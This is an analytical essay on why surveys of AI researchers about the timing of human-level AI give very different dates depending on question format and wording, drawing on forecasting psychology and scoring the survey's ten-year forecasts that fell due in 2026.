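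Hansson and colleagues tested this with the populations of 188 countries. Twenty participants each produced 120 ranges, at 50%, 75% and 100% certainty. Another twenty saw those ranges and judged how likely each was to contain the true population. The second group was overconfident by about 10 percentage points, and the first group by significantly more. The second group then produced ranges of their own and became about as overconfident as the first, so the difference came from the task, not the people. In two further experiments, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004, *Subjective Probability Intervals*) almost eliminated the overconfidence by having people judge ranges instead of producing them.

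Their explanation is that people reason from a few remembered examples and treat them as typical. Someone asked about the population of Burma might recall four other Asian countries. If one of the four has a population within a given range, the person says there is a 25% chance that Burma's does too. Such estimates are right on average because a random sample contains about the right proportion of cases. But four examples rarely include the extremes, so a range based on them is too narrow, and it may also be in the wrong place. For a normal distribution, a range meant to contain 50% of the true values contains only 39% if it is based on four examples and only its narrowness is counted, and 34% if its misplacement is counted too.

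The fixed-probabilities format asks people to produce a range, since the 10% and 90% years enclose the middle 80% of a forecast, while the fixed-years format asks them to judge dates the survey supplies. The explanation should therefore apply here too. For example, suppose a researcher imagines four ways AI could develop, each with a different arrival date for some milestone, and gives the latest date as the 90% year. On average, the latest of n random draws is later than n/(n+1) of the distribution, which is 80% for four draws. A second researcher who is given that year and asked for a probability should therefore answer about 80%, not 90%.

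In the 2016 answers, the drop was larger, from 90% to an average of 63%. People would have to imagine fewer than two scenarios each for n/(n+1) to equal 63%. Hansson and colleagues also point out that the effect disappears if both groups draw on the same examples, as researchers who read the same papers might.

The explanation fails for early dates. The earliest of four imagined dates lies above 20% of the distribution, so people given that date should answer 20%, and the fixed-years format should make early arrival look more likely. For HLMI and other distant events, the format made early arrival look less likely.

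The percentages may also have had little influence on the years people named. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found in five experiments that the width of people's ranges hardly changed with the level of confidence requested. When the researchers later asked people how sure they were of their 90% ranges, the answer could be 50% or lower. The survey's question about narrow tasks asked how many years it would take until a task was feasible with "a high chance (90%)". A respondent who went by the words "a high chance" instead of the number could easily have given a year by which they considered the task 70% or 75% likely to be feasible.

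The answers published by AI Impacts give some support to this. For 13 of the 32 tasks, the median years for 10%, 50% and 90% were exactly 5, 10 and 15 or 5, 10 and 20. These tasks include transcribing speech, assembling LEGO, running a 5-kilometre race and working out the physical laws of a virtual world, which are unlikely to be equally difficult. In the fixed-years format, the chances given for the same 13 tasks within ten years ranged from 20% to 65%. Small samples account for some of that variation, but the repeated 5, 10 and 15 look more like convenient round numbers than separate judgments about 13 technologies.

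Wider ranges aren't necessarily better, though. Earlier researchers had found that when people have to assign a probability to every possible outcome, they give wider ranges, which contain the truth more often. Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people feel obliged to give every listed outcome some probability, even outcomes they think are impossible. This would widen their ranges without making them less sure.

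To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured confidence in the same way for everyone. In one of their ten preregistered studies, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then gave probabilities for eight ranges of points, some gave a 90% range, and some did neither. All said how confident they were of being within five points, and decided whether to bet a 20-cent bonus on it. Across the ten studies, giving a full set of probabilities usually made people more confident and sometimes made no difference, though Hu and Simmons had expected it to make them less confident.

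The flatter curves in the fixed-years format are only weak evidence that the question made researchers more aware of their uncertainty. An obligation to give every outcome some probability probably doesn't explain the curves either, because the survey did not ask for probabilities that add up to 100%, and many respondents entered zero.

### Answers pulled towards an even split

People who have to divide 100% among several possibilities tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) demonstrated this in five studies. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. A later replication of related work, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the effect and found that it depends more on context than expected.

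The three years in the fixed-years format divide the future into four periods, such as the next 10 years, years 10 to 20, years 20 to 50, and everything later. A respondent who split the probability evenly would put 25% in each period, giving a 25% chance that the event has happened by the first of the three years, 50% by the second and 75% by the third. If the fixed-probabilities answers represent what researchers believe without a bias toward this even split, the fixed-years answers should lie between those beliefs and the even split.

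| Event and year | Fixed-probabilities answer | Even split | Fixed-years answer | In between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, 20 years | 90% | 50% | 75% | Yes |
| Retail salesperson, 20 years | 90% | 50% | 60% | Yes |
| Surgeon, 50 years | 90% | 75% | 50% | No, too low |
| Surgeon, 10 years | 10% | 25% | 5% | No, wrong direction |
| HLMI, 40 years | 50% | 75% | 30% | No, wrong direction |
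| AI researcher, 50 years | 50% | 75% | 10% | No, wrong direction |
| Full automation of labor, 50 years | 10% | 75% | 3% | No, wrong direction |

The even split explains the answers for jobs that respondents expected machines to take over soon. For distant events, it should have made the fixed-years answers earlier, but they were later. Respondents may instead have treated each year as a separate yes-or-no question, which would pull every answer towards 50%. That doesn't explain the later answers for HLMI and AI researcher either, because a pull towards 50% can't lower answers that are already at 50%.

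A survey team could measure how much the listed years influence answers by giving different respondents different years. If some people saw 5, 10 and 20 years and others saw 20, 50 and 100, year 20 would be the last date in one list and the first in the other. Respondents who spread their probability evenly across the four periods each list creates would put 75% on the event happening by year 20 with the first list and 25% with the second. The 2016 survey used one set of years per question, so its data can't be used to measure how much the choice of years affected the answers.

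### Zeros, and questions that take the event for granted

In the fixed-years format, the median answer was a 0% chance that AI researchers would be automatable within 10 years, and also 0% for full automation of labor in that time. For the occupation each respondent named as among the last to be automated, the median was 0% even at 20 years.

Very few of the respondents who answered zero can have meant that the event was impossible. A zero is a quick way to say that something isn't worth considering, and it could stand for one chance in fifty or one in a million. The fixed-probabilities format prevents this, because the lowest probability it mentions is 10% and respondents have to name a year for it. Someone who would have answered zero for the next 20 years has to think about when the event's probability stops being negligible.

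Rounding down makes the fixed-years forecast later at the early end, where the explanations based on narrow ranges and the even split are wrong. But it can't fully explain the difference for distant events, because nobody rounds a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years down to 30%.

The fixed-probability format may be partly responsible. Asking how many years it will take for an event to have a 50% or 90% chance assumes that its probability will eventually reach those levels. If a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that machines will ever replace AI researchers, the only correct answer for 50% is "never". The form didn't offer that option, so the researcher may enter a large number instead. In the fixed-years format, the same researcher can enter probabilities that fit this view, such as 10%, 20% and 30%.

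If doubt about whether an event will ever happen contributes to the gap between formats, the gap should be small for events that nearly everyone expects and large for events that many people doubt. Answers near the 50% mark fit this fairly well. At the dates where the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance, the fixed-years group's answers were only 8 points lower on average for the fifteen tasks that seemed ten years away, but 40 points lower for the job of AI researcher. However, such doubt doesn't explain why people were so much less sure of the same easy tasks at 20 years, since they gave most of them at least a 90% chance within 50 years.

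A survey could test this explanation by first asking everyone for the chance that the event will ever happen, and then asking for dates on the assumption that it does. If the dates from the two formats matched, most of the gap would have come from doubts that only one format let people express.

### Turning a question about time around

People's estimates of how long a task takes are also inconsistent with their estimates of how much they can do in a given time. People are known to underestimate how long large tasks take and often overestimate how long small ones take, so they seem to expect to work faster on large tasks. When Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen instead asked how much work people could do in a fixed time, in *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes* (2011), the pattern reversed, and people expected to do a lot in a short period and comparatively little in a long one.

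A summary in The Psychologist attributes the effect to a tendency to judge small amounts of work or time as disproportionately large compared with larger amounts. For example, people expect to read four pages in five minutes because five minutes seems like a decent stretch of time, but they expect two pages to take five minutes because two pages seems like a decent amount of reading.

The fixed-probabilities format resembles asking how long a task will take, and the fixed-years format resembles asking how much will get done in a given time. If this comparison holds, people asked about the next 50 years should underestimate what AI research will achieve, and people asked how long a huge achievement will take should give too short a time. Both errors would make fixed-years answers later for distant events, as they were in the survey. Over short periods the errors reverse, so the fixed-years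 group should be more optimistic about the next 10 years.

This happened for assembling LEGO and imitating a particular singer, but not for most of the tasks. The comparison is also inexact because a probability isn't an amount of work, so a 90% chance of HLMI doesn't mean nine times as much HLMI as a 10% chance.

A combination of two mechanisms fits the forecasts best, because no single mechanism fits both ends. In this explanation, people who name years give ranges that are too narrow, which makes the fixed-years forecasts wider by comparison. People who name probabilities dismiss or doubt distant events that the other question takes for granted, which makes their fixed-years forecasts later. This is a guess based on experiments on country populations and football scores, and nobody has tested it on forecasts of AI.

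### Accuracy in other forecasting experiments

These explanations don't settle which format is more accurate. Narrow ranges count against the fixed-probabilities format, and careless zeros count against the fixed-years format. Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in the literature and averaged the answers from both formats.

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment comparing the two formats. In one, participants were given a probability, shown as a segment of a wheel, and found the matching value of an uncertain quantity. In the other, they were given a value and found the matching probability. The fixed-value method, which corresponds to asking about fixed years, was slightly but consistently better. Its estimates were more accurate and more precise, and its probabilities more reliably rose with the value, as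 they must. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a larger and more recent study, supports the other side, but on a different measure. In it, 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. In the fixed-probability format, people gave the values they associated with 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. In the other format, they divided 100% among five ranges of values.

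Zhu and colleagues compared how well each format identifies good forecasters. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the last was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed values. Accuracy in the surveys between them explained 66% of the variation in accuracy on the remaining questions with fixed probabilities and 17% with fixed values. But the fixed-probability format confused more people. Some entered values in reverse order, and others entered values that rose and then fell, as if drawing a bell curve.

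This is evidence about consistency rather than accuracy, since a format can rank forecasters reliably while making all their forecasts too early by the same amount. Zhu and colleagues also scored the two formats by different rules, so their results don't show which one produced more accurate forecasts.

A dissertation that Wallsten co-supervised, *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, is closer to the AI survey because its questions asked when events would happen. For individual forecasters, using the same dates for every judgment was among the most accurate methods. For the combined forecast of a group, varying the dates from person to person worked better, perhaps because the pull towards an even split then averages out.

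The dissertation also found that gamma curves, the type used in the AI survey, matched people's answers more closely than exponential curves, which are gamma curves with k = 1. But the exponential curves predicted the events better, which suggests that the more flexible gamma curves were fitting noise. This doesn't mean that the AI survey should have used exponential curves. When an event happened long after the last date people had judged, the forecast depended mainly on the assumed curve, and the dissertation advises caution about treating such forecasts as the crowd's beliefs. The 2016 date for full automation of labor relies heavily on that kind of extrapolation.

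### Scoring the forecasts that have fallen due

The last respondents completed the survey on 28 June 2016, so the deadline for its ten-year forecasts passed in mid-2026. The fixed-years group gave these forecasts directly, and the fixed-probabilities group gave them indirectly whenever they answered with 10 years or fewer.

The clearest test comes from nine narrow tasks to which the fixed-probabilities group's median answers gave a 90% chance of being achieved within ten years. The fixed-years group was much less confident about all of them except Angry Birds.

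| Task | Years until 90% (fixed probabilities) | Chance within 10 years (fixed years) | Condition in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone banking | 10 | 40% | No more annoying to customers than human staff |
| Sorting images into new classes | 6.5 | 50% | Trained only on completely different classes |
| StarCraft II | 10 | 70% | Beats the best players half the time, from a video of the screen |
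| Angry Birds | 6 | 90% | Beats the best players on new levels |
| Half of all Atari games | 10 | 40% | Beats novices after 20 minutes of play |
| Folding laundry | 10 | 55% | As fast as a typical clothing-store employee |
| Learning to sort long lists | 10 | 50% | Not given the form of the solution |
| Factoid questions | 10 | 50% | Better than an expert with internet access |
| Poker | 5.5 | 70% | Good enough to win the World Series of Poker |

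The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose, do it in less than a year. This standard is generous because nobody has to have done the task. Some of the nine tasks are easy to judge. The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019, and by 2026 AI models with web search were routinely answering factoid questions. Under the survey's definition, a judge could reasonably count all nine as feasible.

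A stricter judge would require a demonstration that met every condition, and might count three tasks as not yet achieved. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019, but it got its information through a game interface rather than from video. The speed required for laundry and the 20-minute limit for Atari are also easy to miss.

The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The next table treats every fixed-probabilities forecast as exactly 90%, although the probability was somewhat higher for three tasks.

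| Tasks judged not feasible by mid-2026 | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years | Average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| StarCraft | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| StarCraft and laundry | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| StarCraft, laundry and Atari | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Under the generous standard, the fixed-probabilities format, in which respondents named years, is much more accurate. It remains more accurate if any single task fails, and for 29 of the 36 possible pairs of failures. Under the strict standard, with three failures, the fixed-years format is slightly more accurate. The result therefore depends on how a judge reads a few conditions that the survey team wrote in 2016, though most plausible readings favour the fixed-probabilities format.

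The last column supports the team's decision to average. With squared errors, the average of two forecasts always scores at least as well as the two forecasts do on average. In the bottom row, the average scores better than both formats because 90% was too confident and the fixed-years answers were too low on the tasks that succeeded.

The other tasks support the same conclusion, but less strongly. The fixed-probabilities group gave fifteen of them a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, so it scores 0.25 on those tasks whatever happened. The fixed-years group scores 0.35, which is worse, if all fifteen were feasible by the deadline. It scores better than the fixed-probabilities group only if at least three were not, and three are enough only if they are the ones it considered least likely: working out the laws of a virtual world, playing an unfamiliar computer game after ten minutes'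 practice, and composing a Top 40 song.

High-school history essays are easier to judge, because language models could clearly write good ones well before 2026. Respondents asked for years gave a 50% chance within 7 years and a 90% chance within 15, which implies a ten-year probability between 50% and 90%. Respondents asked for probabilities gave a 25% chance within ten years.

Both groups thought AI was unlikely to be able to prove publishable theorems within ten years, with a median probability of 10% in the fixed-probabilities group and 5% in the fixed-years group. AI systems were proving long-standing conjectures by the autumn of 2026, and the definition of feasibility allows a lab up to a year of work, so the task was probably feasible by the deadline. The main doubt is whether machines could also "routinely" come up with theorems worth proving. If the task was feasible, the scores are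 0.81 for fixed probabilities and 0.90 for fixed years, and both groups were badly wrong. If it wasn't, the scores are 0.01 and 0.0025. The better format would have made little difference in either case.

The earlier forecast did better in all of these results because the tasks are closely related and the same progress in deep learning made many of them feasible. If that progress had stalled in 2018, most of the tasks would have remained infeasible, and the fixed-years format would have been more accurate by a wide margin. The nine tasks therefore amount to far fewer than nine independent tests. They show that AI made good progress over the decade and that the people who named years had been more optimistic about it, but not that naming years makes people better forecasters. The scores are also for group medians, most of them from fewer than twenty people, not for the typical respondent.

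The results are even weaker evidence about forecasts for the distant future. In the experiments on ranges, people who produced their own ranges were overconfident, but by the generous standard the 90% forecasts for these nine tasks were underconfident. Forecasts in the same format could still be overconfident about events that depend on every occupation. The truck driver forecasts can't yet help us compare the formats, because both groups gave a 50% chance within 10 years. For retail salespeople, one group gave a 90% chance within 20 years and the other gave 60%, but that period ends in 2036. The largest disagreement, about whether machines will be able to do the job of an AI researcher, has a deadline of 2066.

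## What an expert timeline number measures

Scoring a forecast shows how accurate it was, but not whether the respondent believed it before taking the survey. Phrases like "researchers expect human-level AI by 2061" imply that respondents already held this belief. The task–occupation gap and the format gap make that doubtful, because a firm belief shouldn't move by decades when the question changes slightly.

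Researchers might have settled beliefs that the survey measures with some error. They might have no date in mind and come up with one on the spot, based on whatever the question makes them think of. Or they might give a sound answer to a question the survey team didn't mean to ask, such as when machines will be able to do every narrow, well-specified task.

Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether survey answers reflect settled beliefs. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1956 answers would have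 been worse predictors. Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions and that most of the others answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews in 1975 and concluded instead that most people had stable opinions that vague questions measured badly.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) that most people have partly conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer by averaging the ones that come to mind. The wording and order of the questions affect which thoughts come to mind. An AI researcher might think both that recent progress has been astonishing and that robots are still clumsy. A question about tasks could bring up the first thought, and a request to name one of the last occupations to be automated could bring up the second. The researcher would answer both sincerely, but without having had a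 date in mind beforehand.

Some apparent framing effects come from ambiguity. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, 600 people face a deadly disease. Most respondents prefer saving 200 of them for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options are described in terms of deaths, most prefer the gamble. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* notes that ambiguous descriptions can change the size of such effects. Someone who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" is answering a different question, so their answers to the two versions can differ without being inconsistent.

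The three accounts lead to different expectations.

| | Settled belief, read with error | Answer built on the spot | Sound answer to a different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the same person again | Similar answer, with some scatter | Similar answer only if similar thoughts come to mind | Similar answer, unless the person's views change |
| Averaging over wordings | Approaches the belief if the errors point in opposite directions | Depends on which wordings the team chose | Mixes forecasts of two events |
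| Change between years | Same direction under every wording | Varies with the news and with the wording | Each forecast can move separately |

### Asking the same people again

In the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, 49 of the 2016 respondents answered the original HLMI question again in the same format. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant in such a small group. This shift was much smaller than the one produced by asking about occupations in 2016.

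This stability doesn't show that individuals had settled beliefs. A group's date can stay almost the same while some members move their answers earlier and others move theirs later, and the same wording would tend to prompt similar thoughts each time.

Someone with a settled view of how fast AI is advancing should give early dates for many milestones or late dates for many. But among the researchers newly contacted in 2019, HLMI dates had no statistically significant correlation with dates for narrower milestones, such as a machine writing a bestselling novel. The test was weak because each person forecast only three milestones. A researcher could also coherently expect quick progress on novels and slow progress on everything else. Still, if respondents had based all their dates on one view of the pace of AI, there should have been some correlation.

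The 2019 survey also counts against the idea that respondents were carefully answering the exact question. Its looser definition required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than all of them, but its 50% date was 2060, slightly later than the 2058 from the 2016 answers when analysed the same way. Researchers may have come to expect slower progress between the surveys, hiding the effect of the easier definition. The 14-year shift among the 49 people asked twice makes this possible, though that shift may have been chance.

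The format gap also reappeared. People asked for years gave HLMI dates 57% closer than people asked for probabilities. When the 2019 team included personal characteristics and survey features in one regression, format was the only significant predictor of a person's date. Both groups were forecasting the same event, so a misunderstanding of "task" can't explain the gap.

Most researchers probably had no date in mind before the survey. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much thought respondents had given to when HLMI would arrive, and only 7.6% said "a great deal". Respondents also seem to have had little idea of how their views compared with other people's. Only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing, yet about 15% put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 4% or less, and about 15% put it at 75% or more.

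The best explanation for these results is that at least most respondents worked out their answers when asked. The small group who had thought hard about the subject may well have had settled beliefs. If so, both gaps should be smaller among them, which researchers could check in the survey data.

### Levels and changes

A number can be arbitrary and still change for good reasons. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write the last two digits of their social security number as a price and say whether they would buy various products for that amount. The students then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered about $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. But nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. An irrelevant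 number affected how much they offered overall, but the differences between products still made sense. Later experiments found weaker effects, so the size of the result is uncertain.

If timeline answers work the same way, we should trust the year itself less than a change in answers to an unchanged question. For example, between 2022 and 2023 the dates moved earlier for tasks and occupations, and for HLMI in both formats. Grace and colleagues tested the change among people who had named years, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers.

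| Event | Fall in the number of years until a 50% chance, 2022 to 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Occupation named as among the last | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| Full automation of labor | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

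The team made 39 such comparisons, including those for the 32 narrow tasks. Thirteen showed a statistically significant change, all toward earlier dates. Chance alone would have produced about two significant changes, in either direction.

The number of years by which a forecast moved still depends on the wording. The aggregate forecast moved by 13 years for HLMI and 48 for full automation of labor. But the expected wait fell by about 35% in both cases, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for full automation. "Researchers' expected wait fell by about a third" is therefore a better summary than either number of years.

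This agreement could mean that experts have settled beliefs about timelines and that the occupation question lengthens their answers by a constant factor. It could also mean that experts form their answers when asked and are influenced by the news. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and its success was both real evidence about AI and an example that experts would easily recall.

The change from 2016 to 2022 is harder to explain by a constant distortion, because the wait for HLMI fell by 18% while the wait for full automation rose by 16%. This may be due to chance, since the occupation groups were so small, but we can't tell from those surveys whether expert opinion moved toward earlier or later dates.

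Comparisons for narrow tasks are also inconclusive. In 2019, 13 of 18 milestones had earlier dates than in 2016, including writing a bestselling novel, which moved from 2059 to 2034. But Grace and colleagues report that in the later surveys, 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later. Opinion could have shifted toward earlier dates and then toward later ones, though that would be surprising during years of rapid progress in language models. The 2019 team also reworded many of the questions, as AI Impacts notes, and asked when milestones would be achieved publicly instead of when they would be feasible.

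Some comparisons within a single year are consistent across surveys or question formats. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In both formats, respondents expected the automation of truck drivers well before that of AI researchers. Researchers also disagreed widely within each wording and format, so framing effects can't account for all of the disagreement. The surveys can't establish whether AI researchers think machines will more likely than not surpass people this century, because the answer is yes for questions about tasks and no for questions about occupations.

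### Whether to pool the wordings

Adamczewski argues for combining the task and occupation answers into one forecast, because readers will remember a single number anyway and publishing two lets them pick the one that suits their opinions. Combining them produced the pooled date of 2073. Adamczewski adds that science routinely combines things that are alike in some ways and different in others, but has only "moderate" confidence in the overall argument. The separate results would remain available.

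Whether pooling the two formats improves the number depends on the size and direction of their errors. Suppose a typical researcher really believes that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years. The 2023 answers were 34 years in the fixed-years format and 17 in the other, so the first was 9 years too late and the second 8 years too early. Their average, 25.5 years, is off by only half a year. But if the researcher really believes 40 years, both answers are too early, and the average is off by 14.5 years, compared with 6 for the fixed-years format alone.

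The same applies to predicting the event itself. The pooled date of 2073 is closer than both separate dates, 2047 and 2116, only if the correct date lies between 2060 and about 2094. If machines met both definitions in 2035, the HLMI date would be 12 years too late, and pooling it with the occupation answers would increase the error to 38 years.

Larger samples don't remove framing effects. Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate, because individual errors tend to cancel. But a question's wording exposes everyone who receives it to the same influence. More than 800 people answered the HLMI question in each format in 2023, and the two groups' dates were still 17 years apart.

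Combining the two formats is easier to defend than combining the two events, because respondents are predicting the same thing in both formats. The formats also seem to have opposite weaknesses, with ranges that are too narrow in one and zeros entered carelessly in the other.

Whether to pool the task and occupation answers depends on why they differ. If naming an occupation that is hard to automate makes people too pessimistic, and failing to think of one makes them too optimistic, the errors are in opposite directions and pooling should help. But if respondents read "task" narrowly, the HLMI answers are forecasts of an easier event, and averaging them with the occupation answers gives a date that is a forecast of neither event.

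Pooled results are also hard to describe accurately. Adamczewski suggests describing the 2073 result as a forecast of when it will be feasible to automate "all tasks or occupations", but 2073 is too late for that event and too early for the one described by changing "or" to "and", if the published forecasts are treated as one set of beliefs. With "or", the event happens as soon as either condition holds, so it is at least as likely as HLMI and its probability reaches 50% by 2047 at the latest. With "and", the event is no more likely than full automation of labor, so its probability reaches 50% in 2116 at the earliest.

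The pooled date also depends on the choice of weights. Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight, although occupations supplied only 31% of the answers. A survey with three questions about tasks and one about occupations could produce an earlier pooled date from people with the same views. Extra wordings might help to locate beliefs that respondents already hold, but if respondents construct their answers when asked, there is no obvious set of wordings to average over, and the pooled date partly reflects how many versions of each question the team happened to write.

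### Whether the gap discredits the survey

AI Impacts, which helped organise the survey, calls the experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable", and Grace and colleagues treat the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of even the combined answers. They still consider the forecasts informative, because AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop.

AI Impacts gives two further reasons for surveying experts. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and the survey shows that some are. Second, governments already rely on guesses about a technology's effects when they decide to regulate it or speed it up, and informed guesses are often better than unacknowledged ones.

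The first reason is sound, but it supports only claims that don't depend on an exact date. The second would justify using a rough estimate, though a government would prepare differently for 2047 than for 2116. AI Impacts largely accepts this, and says that investigating more thoroughly is often a better response to the forecasts than acting on the exact numbers.

Adamczewski mentions in a footnote that "purists" might draw a more radical conclusion from the answers' sensitivity to framing, namely that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable", not that experts disagree. Adamczewski considers this a rather philosophical point and argues that useful results require aggregation anyway. But it matters in practice, because if opinion is undefined, a more precise average doesn't bring anyone closer to what researchers believe, and the money would be better spent on helping respondents think the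 question through before they answer.

A former AI Impacts researcher who analysed the gap could not tell whether the median AI researcher thinks general AI is achievable in the foreseeable future or perhaps never, because a date as late as 2116 is an extrapolation and might as well mean "maybe never". The 2023 raw answers partly contradict this. Among people who named years, the median answer was a 90% chance of full automation of labor within 100 years, though their question assumed that it would eventually become that likely. The other half's median answer was a 10% chance within 50 years, which is compatible with almost any view of the more distant future, so the doubt is justified for them.

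Some critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, go further and argue that the 69-year gap calls into question the survey and every other attempt to date human-level AI. This is a reasonable view of the 50% date, but some conclusions hold under every wording the survey used. One is that AI researchers don't dismiss the possibility of human-level AI. Even the respondents who gave the latest forecasts, who were asked for the probability that all occupations would be automatable, gave an average chance of 12% within 20 years.

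The critics' argument would also count against most other surveys. AI Impacts found the gap only because it asked different versions of the question, and a survey with a single version may be just as sensitive to wording without anyone noticing. Yarrow (2025) makes this point in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post about a different survey. But Yarrow overstates the example by attributing the 69 years essentially to the change from "tasks" to "occupations", when the two blocks of questions also differed in other ways.

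### Two other disputes about wording

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger framing effect in 2023. According to Yarrow's account of the study, by Ezra Karger and others, members of the public who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others, who saw examples of unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second. By comparison, the 2023 medians for the chance of HLMI or full automation within 20 years differed by at most a factor of 25, from 2% to 50%.

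The two groups in that experiment differed both in the examples they saw and in how they entered their answers, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. People tend to type whole numbers into a percentage box, so they are unlikely to enter 1 in 15 million. The examples, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, may also have led people to think the answer should be tiny.

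AI Impacts doubts that its respondents mean a tiny probability when they answer 5%. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a failed attempt to write a very small number. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher answers.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey included four versions of a question about extinction or similarly bad outcomes. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. These answers varied much less with wording than the timelines did. But respondents gave percentages in all four versions, and none of the versions supplied odds for comparison. If the percentage format inflates answers, it inflates all four, so comparing them can't show whether it does.

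A dispute over the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts for forecasts about AI, prompted Yarrow's post. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. No scenario had progress stalling. Yarrow argued that this set of scenarios could anchor respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

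One of the report's authors replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that best matched reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some people had even thought the slow scenario described what AI could already do. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued the results showed no sign of a large effect. The average answer for the slow scenario was only 28%, so most experts can't have thought it set a very high minimum.

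Yarrow replied to Tereick that the results of one version can't show how much its wording mattered. If experts had put 95% on the slow scenario, someone could equally have said that the experts had seen through the framing. Yarrow is right, and the point applies to both sides. Without a second version that includes a stagnation scenario, nobody can tell whether the three scenarios shifted the answers.

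A second problem with the same question was that readers misunderstood what the answers measured, though the answers themselves were sound. The institute had reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Yarrow illustrated the difference with a volcano. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should predict that 100% of volcanologists will later say it erupted, since they will all know. A predicted share of 23% therefore needn't mean a probability of 23%. The institute corrected its report to describe the numbers as predicted shares of the panel. One panel member, who had cited the figure as a probability, admitted misunderstanding the question even after answering it.

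### How the dates are passed on

Most people learn of these forecasts from someone else's summary. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint about the 2023 survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Seven gave the HLMI date, one of those also gave the date for full automation of labor, and the other 13 gave neither.

Seven articles are a small sample, but if the date in each of the six that gave only one had been chosen by coin toss, all six would have given the HLMI date only one time in 64. The writers could have chosen HLMI without looking for an early date, because it sounds more like the "artificial general intelligence" that many of them write about, it comes first in the paper, and more than twice as many people answered the question about it. Their readers learn that researchers expect machines to surpass people by 2047, but not that a similar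 question gave 2116.

Grace and colleagues put both dates in their paper's abstract, but shorter versions of the result tend to omit the later one. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gave both dates in its article on the survey, though the article's web address mentions only a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years.

Adamczewski recommends replacing the single 50% date with two points on the curve, for example by saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. This conveys uncertainty much better than one year does. However, the range combines answers to differently worded questions, so a reader would mistake all of it for uncertainty about one event and wouldn't learn that the wording affected the answers.

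To report a timeline number fairly, a writer needs to state who answered and when, what machines would have to do, and how the date changed with the question. For the latest published results, the sentence could read: "In 2023, AI researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but a separate group asked about every occupation gave 2116." A second sentence could add that the 2047 date was an average of two question formats, which gave 2040 and 2057.
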